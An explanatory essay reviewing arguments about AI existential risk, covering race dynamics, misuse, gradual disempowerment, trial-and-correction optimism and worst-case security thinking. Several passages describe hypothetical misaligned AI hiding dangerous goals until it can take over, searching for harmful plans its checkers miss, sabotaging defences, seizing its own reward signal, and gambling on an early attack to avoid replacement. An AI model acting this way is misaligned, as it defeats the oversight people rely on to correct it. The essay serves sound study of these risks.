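The conclusion depends on how bad each country thinks it would be to live under the other. In the example, if your country values a rival-led world at less than a ninth of a world it leads, racing is the better choice whether or not the rival holds back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma after all. A leader who thinks foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction would be in that position.

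A player who doesn't believe in the risk makes a race harder to avoid. Suppose the rival government puts the risk of extinction at 1% no matter who builds superintelligence or how quickly. By its estimate, racing against a slow opponent is worth 0.99 and going slowly is worth about 0.74, so it will race whatever your country does. Your country, which still believes in the danger, then races too, because racing is worth 0.35 to it and going slowly is worth only 0.20. Carlsmith considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both players would welcome an enforceable agreement. The disbeliever has no reason to want one, since it sees no safety benefit in going slowly together and would have to wait longer for the benefits of superintelligence.

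Restraint becomes easier if we instead assume that both countries build superintelligence and their safety efforts fail independently. Humanity then survives only if both efforts succeed, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With the values used above, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.15 and going slowly is worth 0.20, so your country does better to go slowly even if its rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether a second superintelligence would add a new danger or merely replace the first one.

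The same incentives affect companies. A company with a six-month lead can spend six months on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But if every company speeds up to gain a lead, none may have much of one to burn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated. A company would behave this way if it wanted restraint but expected its rivals to race, or if it only wanted to look cautious.

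### Dangerous knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people worry too much about whether superintelligence will escape human control. He thinks the basic danger is the power it gives to whoever wields it, human or machine. He is most concerned about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet, but Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, as Nielsen describes it, is that such recipes exist and can be discovered. Superintelligence could find them much sooner than human scientists would.

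One of Nielsen's candidates is a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working toward mirror life were worried enough to abandon the work and publish a warning in *Science*.

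Very few people would want to use such a recipe for ruin, but some would. If one person in a hundred million were willing, there would be about 80 such people in the world. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to one historian, the police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, but Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

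Alignment protects against people who would misuse AI only if every sufficiently capable system refuses to help them. Armed forces are unlikely to accept the limits that companies put on consumer products, and other developers will set different limits. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

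Nielsen even suspects that alignment work has added to the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to be a commercial product, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the race toward superintelligence. He believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. His conclusion holds only if the time lost to the race outweighs the reduced risk of a rogue AI. A reader persuaded by MIRI would have reason to doubt that, although MIRI also thinks today's alignment methods won't work on superintelligence.

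Nielsen takes most seriously the reply that people usually deal with dangers as they appear. Laboratories can screen orders for viral sequences, police can investigate cults, and defenders will have superintelligence too. Nielsen answers that this works only if institutions keep up, and that some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against.

One of his own examples partly supports the sceptics, though. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought there was a very simple way to make a bomb. After he said so in print, at least two people worked out plausible home-made designs. Nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. A scarce ingredient can stop people who know how to make a weapon, but it offers less protection against a virus, which copies itself once someone has made it.

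### War and the concentration of power

A race toward superintelligence could lead to war before anyone wins it. Governments can count each other's missiles, but they have no reliable way to compare AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues argue that two rivals could therefore both go to war expecting to win. A government might also attack because it feared falling hopelessly behind. Its nuclear deterrent would be worthless if the rival's AI could locate all its submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

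The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would happen, because he thinks countries could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Faster warfare would also tempt governments to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might instead reduce these risks by helping countries monitor arms agreements and correct misunderstandings. But countries must be somewhat willing to cooperate before they can use AI that way, and a race makes them less willing.

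Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nuclear-armed states could see a rival's progress toward superintelligence as a threat to their survival and respond with force. He also expects AI that can replace people to concentrate wealth and political power in the hands of whoever controls it.

Power seized with the help of superintelligent machines could be hard to take back. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Machines that reliably pursued their owner's aims would not refuse. So solving alignment would make a coup easier, unless the machines' aims included respect for the law or several independent people had to approve the orders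 given to them.

Nielsen and Aguirre describe dangers that call for opposite precautions. If a few organisations kept superintelligence to themselves, a cult would have trouble getting a recipe for ruin, but those organisations would have extraordinary power over everyone else. If everyone had access, power would be spread more evenly, but more people could get such recipes. Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power, because many schemes for international restraint would concentrate control over AI.

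### How people could lose power gradually

All these scenarios involve what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls *decisive risk*, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts this with *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an otherwise survivable shock brings it down, much as rust can weaken a bridge for thirty years until an ordinary lorry is too heavy for it. In her scenario, the harms include manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. Each is a familiar problem with its own experts and regulators, who may never add up the combined damage.

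*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any sudden shock. Companies look after workers and customers partly because they need their labour and money, and governments respond to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that restricts AI may fall behind those that don't.

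Changes in the economy, politics and culture can also reinforce each other. Companies that earn money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for looser rules, and AI-written news and entertainment can make AI's growing role seem natural. If people eventually lost the ability to reverse these changes, it would be an existential catastrophe.

Competition could push companies to replace people even if AI is aligned and gives good advice. Every manager in an industry might learn from an honest AI that replacing people will eventually leave everyone powerless, and each might still do it because the others will. Aligned AI would still help people to protect themselves. A worker could ask her AI whether her influence was shrinking and what to do about it, and voters could tax the owners of AI and share the money. Voters could also pass a law to stop companies from replacing people, provided they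 act while their government still depends on them.

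## The case that AI can be made safe by trial and correction

A race to build superintelligence is less frightening if people can fix AI's faults as they appear. Engineers made cars and planes far safer by building a model, seeing how it failed and changing the next one, without first working out a complete theory of crashes. Barnett and colleagues, who reject the comparison between AI training and human evolution, expect developers to make AI safe the same way.

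Supporters of this view think trial and correction is already making AI safer. OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although the company never found a general solution to alignment. It released models, watched what went wrong and corrected the faults in later versions.

Trial and correction works only if people survive the failures they learn from. Barnett and colleagues expect that they will, because there are many degrees of power between harmless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, couldn't easily be switched off, but it couldn't take over the world either. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer than the last. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but by then people would have met many moderately enhanced humans and could have changed course if something was going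 wrong.

Both examples involve slow change. Each generation of enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, and Microsoft took decades to reach its present size. Microsoft also consists of people, who can resign or testify against it. METR's recent measurements suggest that the length of task AI can complete is growing tenfold a year. If that continues, AI could pass through the middle range much faster. Barnett and colleagues give good reasons to think the range exists, but they don't show how long AI will spend in it.

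### Whether the pessimists' theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against. Millions of people use AI every day, often for things its training never covered, and they hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about a chatbot's goals. Yet they treat chatbot misbehavior as support for their theory, citing cases such as xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming a flatterer after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and very human, which suggests that AI picks up human drives rather than alien ones.

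Some arithmetic shows how much friendly chatbots should reassure us. Suppose the pessimists' theory gives a 90% chance that today's chatbots would be mostly friendly, and the optimists' theory gives 99%. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should then put the optimists' theory at

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

If both theories predicted friendly chatbots, then these chatbots are therefore only weak evidence for optimism. Pessimists can't claim them as support either, and must say honestly what they would have predicted before anyone had seen a chatbot. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that AI as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly.

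A theory can also be hard to test today but still testable. Years of ordinary traffic don't refute an engineer's warning that a bridge will collapse under a fifty-tonne lorry. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they ask for a falsifiable prediction about weaker AI. A commenter under their essay replies that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, because deceiving its trainers takes ability. This implies a prediction, namely that AI should get better at deception as it gets better at everything else.

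Barnett and colleagues' view also needs a test. They think the most plausible future risks already have precedents, such as flattery and cheating to get a higher score. If optimists dismiss each new kind of misbehaviour as human-like, or as a fault that the next version will fix, no evidence could count against their theory either.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are optimistic for reasons that depend less on giving AI the right goals. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products each take time. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Instead, they foresee a world in which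 AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's jobs. They call this the median outcome, but they don't give it a probability or try to predict what would follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control because they distinguish between what AI can do and what people let it do. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that those who fear superintelligence expect more capable AI to become more powerful almost automatically, so they concentrate on keeping it under control once it is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that greater capability brings power, and they want institutions and regulators to keep people in charge of how much power AI gets. For example, a hospital may own a program that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do and still not let it order surgery.

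This is a real safeguard, but competition can weaken it if rival hospitals let their programs do more. And slow adoption restrains only those who follow the usual procedures. In the May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI that stole money or copied itself to other computers without permission would not have to wait either.

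Kapoor and Narayanan therefore make a different argument about attackers, that resilience (society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) protects people better than prevention. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium or something equally scarce. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, since the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If governments relied on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the policy, and the resulting harm would be worse because nobody had prepared other defences.

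Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years, automated tools have found weaknesses in software on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, because companies had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend similar defensive measures against biological attacks. Even if AI explains how to make a pathogen, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so suppliers can screen orders and governments can track dangerous materials.

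Some supporters of trial and correction admit that the early years of internet security were rough. Fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites, and AI could put schools, hospitals and power grids at similar risk. These supporters also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience so far. But the approach works best when people can recover from the first attack, as a company does when it repairs its website within days. A society could not recover after one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" had killed most of its members.

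### The normal-technology view in 2026

This year's progress has not changed Narayanan's mind, but it has led him to say more about when he would be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He still considers his framework correct unless something causes a sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

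Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development. In a note on that estimate, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and that faster progress wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way, because people will still have to do the work that nobody can define clearly enough to hand over. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will come up with similar ideas.

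METR's October assessment of Anthropic challenges part of this argument. Handing work to AI does seem to have sped up the company, but doubling the pace is still far short of an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan is glad that AI research still has to wait for people, because this gives them chances to check what AI is doing. He thinks people could lose control if full recursive self-improvement removed those checks, and he would rather see regulation target such self-improvement than the amount of computing power a developer uses. This brings him closer to the pessimists, and his remaining disagreement with them is largely about whether companies will remove people from the process. Companies in a race have an obvious reason to do so, because people slow the work down.

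In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI brings either something like utopia or human extinction by 2030. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that tests miss some misaligned behaviour. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within ten years, someone builds and deploys AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply.

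They disagree about AI that is much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can help to manage AI even if nobody solves alignment, whereas the *AI 2027* forecasters expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that control is enough and that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI. Showing that controls work on today's systems would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already expect that.

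### Whether defenders will have the same tools

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that *AI 2027* underestimates humanity's defences. In the ending where everyone dies, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects nearly all of humanity with a dozen engineered diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin doubts that disease could so easily wipe out people who, in this scenario, have already cured cancer and ageing. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters in people's buildings.

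He gives rough figures for how such defences might combine. Cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, devices that immediately alert people to an infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. These defences would lower that number to about 0.8, and a disease dies out when each case leads to fewer than one new case.

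Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use AI to find and fix the flaws in critical software before releasing it, leaving none for an attacker's AI to exploit. Someone facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could have a loyal AI, only slightly less capable, point out the other AI's tricks. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world, if they created a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

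He says his argument holds only if the dominant AI does not control everyone's police and armed forces, cannot hack all their defences at once, and has not convinced people that they don't need to defend themselves. He still wants to slow AI down, because he thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and even less dangerous in thirty.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, objects that nobody in it learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The AI that designs the air filters and checks messages for manipulation would therefore also be misaligned, and could sabotage the defences it was building. A rival developer might eventually build trustworthy AI, but Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lag would be too long. Yudkowsky adds in the same discussion that defences are often not ready when the danger arrives.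 Some people have become psychotic after talking to chatbots, and he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it.

Another participant, Tom Davidson, is more hopeful because an AI might need years to build the physical equipment for a takeover, which would make a six-month lag less serious. To catch sabotage, he suggests that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and become suspicious if the AI had left out a very good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would agree on what an omission meant, because the AI could work enthusiastically on dozens of projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and there would always be an innocent explanation.

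Buterin's plan therefore still depends on alignment, because someone must have trustworthy AI that isn't too far behind the leader, though not every system has to be aligned. Buterin and Kokotajlo both acknowledge that the plan becomes more plausible the more time people have to prepare.

### The dispute over one critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares think trial and correction will stop working once an AI is strong enough to take over. Developers can study and retrain a weaker AI, but a successful takeover would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Safety methods tested only on weaker AI must therefore work "on the first try", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote.

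If AI ever becomes able to take over, nobody will have tested a safety method on anything as powerful as the first system that could. Every new airliner also has a first flight, but test pilots usually survive it because engineers have learned so much from earlier planes and wind tunnels. The risk from the first such AI therefore depends largely on how much people can learn from weaker AI.

Barnett and colleagues think developers can learn a great deal by trial and correction. They assume that AI will spend a long time between weak and unstoppable, so developers will have time to notice and fix faults, and that the fixes will keep working as AI grows stronger. On this view, the first AI that could take over would be only slightly more capable than the last one that couldn't, and would probably behave in much the same way.

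Yudkowsky and Soares see a sharp divide, but they think even a gradual transition wouldn't save us. They compare AI to dragons that someone is trying to enslave. Whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly would hardly matter, because they would wait until they were all fully grown and then attack. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help.

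Having many generations of AI in which to correct mistakes helps only if developers can detect dangerous goals along the way. Suppose an AI has a dangerous goal, and developers have a 30% chance of finding and removing it in each generation. The chance that it remains after *n* generations is 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% after two generations and about 3% after ten, so the extra generations greatly reduce the risk. But if the AI successfully hides its goal until it is strong enough to overpower humans, the chance of discovery in each earlier generation is zero, and ten generations are no safer than two.

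The truth could easily lie between these extremes. Some AI systems might overestimate their strength and attack too early, as plotters of failed coups have done. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within a month might gamble on a poor chance of success. Failures like these would be survivable warnings, and a longer middle period would probably produce more of them. Developers would still have to remove the goal behind the attack, not just the behaviour they had caught.

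OpenAI's record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can correct faults that users notice and complain about, such as ignoring instructions. It is much weaker evidence that they can correct a fault that an AI has a reason to hide. Similarly, if a cashier has been honest for ten years under constant surveillance, the bank still doesn't know whether he would steal from an open vault when he thinks nobody is watching.

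### Naming what would save humanity

In "AI Survival Stories", the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne challenge optimists to say exactly what will keep humanity alive. They start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider four things that could prevent it. AI might reach a technical plateau and never become powerful enough. People might ban or abandon the development of more powerful AI (a cultural plateau). Powerful AI might be aligned. Or people might oversee it so reliably that they could stop it from doing serious harm. Kate Vredenburgh discusses these possibilities in a reply, "AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle".

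The optimists differ in which of these they count on. Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on alignment, which they expect developers to achieve by correcting one fault after another. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on oversight. Newport (2026) counts on a technical plateau. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be enough. But companies have other methods besides making models bigger, and METR's measurements show progress speeding up, with little sign yet of a plateau.

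Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the chance that each of the four possibilities saves humanity, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄).

If each of the four has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An optimist can be confident in just one of the four. Someone who gives alignment a 90% chance and each of the others only 10% gets about a 7% chance that all four fail.

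The same formula shows how pessimistic MIRI is. Its figure of more than 90% assumes that governments don't step in, so the cultural plateau can mostly be left out. For the formula to give 90%, the other three possibilities can each have only about a 3.5% chance.

Harms's complaint about splitting an event into many steps also applies to dividing survival into four possibilities, because the catastrophe happens only if all four safeguards fail. If someone thought of a fifth safeguard and gave it a 50% chance too, the 6% would fall to 3%, though nothing in the world had changed. The safeguards could also fail for the same reason. A race between companies would make a ban less likely and leave less time for alignment and for building reliable oversight. If a ban failed because of a race, the estimates for alignment and oversight should therefore be lower too.

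Vredenburgh objects to the model's structure, in which a single success is enough. If AI reaches a technical plateau, for example, humanity no longer has to worry about a ban, alignment or oversight. She thinks this makes sense for sudden catastrophes such as an AI takeover. It doesn't work for the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, because companies and governments can keep expanding their use of AI even if it never becomes more capable.

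The objection could raise the estimated risk considerably. Suppose each of the four possibilities would prevent a sudden catastrophe but leave a 10% chance of an accumulative one. If each possibility has a 50% chance, humanity has a 94% chance of avoiding a sudden catastrophe. The chance of an accumulative catastrophe is a tenth of that, or about 9%, which raises the overall risk from 6% to nearly 16%.

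Accumulative risk is also a problem for trial and correction, because people may not see a failure until it is too late to correct it. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash in reserve over several decades. When one bank ran short, it could borrow from another, so nobody saw failures that would have led to stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock could bring down the whole system. Central banks now run stress tests to work out how well banks would cope with a shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for a society that depends on AI.

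Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on powerful AI. Vredenburgh agrees where the danger is a sudden catastrophe, but harm that builds up gradually may not produce an accident in time. The accident would also have to be bad enough to persuade people to support a ban without being the catastrophe itself. A regulator could make such an accident more likely by deliberately keeping safety rules loose, but would then be using the victims merely as a means to save others. Vredenburgh concludes that if regulators refuse to do this, humanity's survival will depend largely on luck. This conclusion is too gloomy if developers have a good chance of solving alignment, but it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a ban after the first disaster.

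## Why engineers design for the worst case

Engineers who don't want to depend on luck often design for the worst case. The habit is strongest in computer security, where a system has to withstand people trying to break it. AI researchers borrowed the habit from security and defend it with several arguments, only some of which give any reason to think superintelligence will go badly.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

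The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them live to any address he wrote down. He also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most customers would have been pleased, but she wondered who else could have driven it away.

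Ordinary engineers think mostly about failures that nobody intends. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, Schneier calls this programming "Murphy's computer", where the program has to cope with random errors. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe the harder job of coping with an opponent who can alter messages at will. They point out that some security protocols consist of only two to five messages, yet people still find bugs in them years after publication.

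Suppose a program crashes on one input in a billion. If customers enter a thousand random inputs a day, they will crash it about once every 2,700 years, but an attacker who works out which input causes the crash can enter it immediately. The average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of security, and the designer has to ask whether any fatal input exists.

Such flaws can be hard to see. For example, a program might compare a password with the correct one letter by letter and stop at the first mistake. It answers only yes or no, but it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who can time the answers precisely can find the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

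Security professionals therefore fix oddities even when they can't see how anyone would exploit them. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving misdirected messages, some with bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. NASA is similarly strict even though it has no opponent. It wouldn't accept software that crashes when seven planets line up, however unlikely that is, because nobody can count on repairing a space probe after launch.

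Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* applies this way of thinking to AI. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay and others realised that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal itself. But developers choose what AI to build, unlike a bank, which can't choose its burglars. Yudkowsky doesn't think people could make anything secure against a hostile superintelligence, so his first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to hurt them.

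### Five reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), he separates them partly by how a researcher relying on each one could answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched.

**A misaligned AI optimises against the people checking it.** Suppose such an AI proposes plans, and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. The AI can search for a harmful plan that all ten will miss, and it will probably find one. Shlegeris would agree with a sceptic that such plans are unusual, but the AI is searching for them. The sceptic has to show that the AI isn't doing this, or that it couldn't find such a plan if it tried.

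Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has more ways to produce an AI that only pretends to be aligned than one that really is. This would be dangerous even if nobody chose a deceptive AI on purpose. Any debate with a sceptic who finds this far-fetched should be about what proportion of the AI systems that training might produce are aligned. If half of them were, humanity would have an even chance.

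Shlegeris had been confusing these two reasons until shortly before he wrote the essay. The difference affects which precautions are useful. If a misaligned AI has ten ways to pass a safety test, blocking nine of them achieves very little, because it will use the tenth. But if one training run in ten produces a misaligned AI, better methods that reduce that to one in a hundred remove 90% of the risk.

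**A solution to the hardest case also covers the easier ones.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most people's messages interest nobody. A code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, some alignment researchers assume they will have no tools for looking inside a network. They expect to have some, but they want a method that works without them.

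This approach is useful only if the hardest case has a solution. No builder could meet a requirement that every house survive a direct hit by a meteorite, for example. In the discussion under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a commenter who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions says that most of them make the problem impossible to solve. He didn't think anyone could make a language model fully resistant to hostile inputs with the techniques then available.

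**Many small dangers add up.** A terrorist might join the staff who label an AI's training data and corrupt it. Shlegeris thinks this unlikely, but he can imagine perhaps a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible. If each has a 0.1% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A researcher can therefore agree that the terrorist will probably never turn up and still think it worth someone's time to check the staff.

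**Effort makes more difference in some scenarios than in others.** A researcher might work on a bad scenario, even if she expects a better one, because that is where her work could change the outcome. Shlegeris bases this argument on a simple model of how progress affects the chance of success.

### Where a little progress helps most

Let *x* be the amount of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem. In the model, the chance of success *p* follows a *logistic curve*, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

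*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A little more progress raises the chance of success, *p*, in proportion to the slope of the curve, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0099 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which a security expert declines to advise a careless company building drones to trade goods. She puts the odds against its drones being secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Her advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success by only 0.0004 percentage points. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

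Now imagine an optimist and a pessimist who agree that alignment could be easy, middling or hard, but disagree about which is likely. Each multiplies the slope by the probability of that world:

| | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Slope, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Optimist's probability | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Value of progress to the optimist | 0.0079 | 0.0375 | 0.0005 |
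| Pessimist's probability | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Value of progress to the pessimist | 0.0005 | 0.0375 | 0.0079 |

Both should prepare for the middling world, where their work is worth nearly five times as much as in the world each thinks most likely. The optimist therefore prepares for a worse world than she expects, and the pessimist for a better one. With these probabilities, even the pessimist would be wrong to assume the worst and prepare for the hard world. For this reason, a commenter on Shlegeris's essay calls the logistic curve a moderating force.

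The result also depends on how probable the middling world is. Someone who gave it only 3%, and gave the other 97% entirely to the easy world or entirely to the hard one, would do slightly better to prepare for the more likely world. And the model ignores what other people are doing. If everyone else is already preparing for the middling world, a newcomer may be more useful elsewhere.

### Belief and choice of work

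Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft of the essay, suggested reducing Shlegeris's list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. An AI working against you and a training process that mostly produces misaligned systems are both reasons to believe in a bad outcome. The eavesdropper and the logistic curve only help researchers choose what to work on. Small dangers fall under both questions, because each one is improbable but together they may not be.

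A fire inspector spends all day thinking about fires without expecting most buildings to burn down. People who heard her talk about nothing else might overestimate the danger to their own homes. Alignment researchers can mislead the public in the same way. They may also mislead themselves if, after years of assuming the worst, they forget that it was an assumption. So before counting a researcher's grim scenario as evidence for the forecast of catastrophe, it makes sense to ask, as Phuong does, whether the researcher believes it will happen or has only chosen to work on it.

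### Whether training has an opponent

Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network during training, has no goal of producing a dangerous AI, so Shlegeris concludes that the risk at this stage depends on how common dangerous systems are among those that training might produce, not on whether any are possible. But once training has produced a misaligned AI that understands its situation, developers do have an opponent, because the AI may behave well to avoid correction.

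Yudkowsky thinks that selection can cause trouble without any opponent. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he warns that it can push a system into strange states that its designer never imagined. For example, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults, to see whether group selection could make them restrain their breeding. Some populations did become less fertile, but in others the insects ate more of the eggs and larvae, which also reduced the number of adults.

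Critics accept some of this. A commenter under Arbital's page finds it sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something will do so in unexpected ways, but much more speculative to assume that gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it does something impressive. Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who don't aim for it, though this relies again on the disputed analogy with evolution. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the researcher Quintin Pope responds to Yudkowsky's related worry that an AI trained to predict people's preferences might try to make those preferences easier to predict. He argues that such a system makes predictions without wanting to predict well, just as people see without making good eyesight their main goal.

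The commenter on Arbital also points out that a precaution can use up effort needed elsewhere. If a safety method makes AI a hundred times as expensive, hardly anyone will use it, so it will fail before any clever AI defeats it. He would rather fix such problems first and become stricter once researchers know which methods might work.

### Testing the Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) makes the strongest claims for worst-case analysis in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that safe and highly capable AI is mathematically impossible. Yao anticipates the objection that programmers willingly use methods with a bad worst case, such as quicksort, which sorts nearly all lists quickly but a few very slowly. Yao replies that advanced AI is different because a capable AI with misaligned aims will seek out the rare cases in which its safeguards fail.

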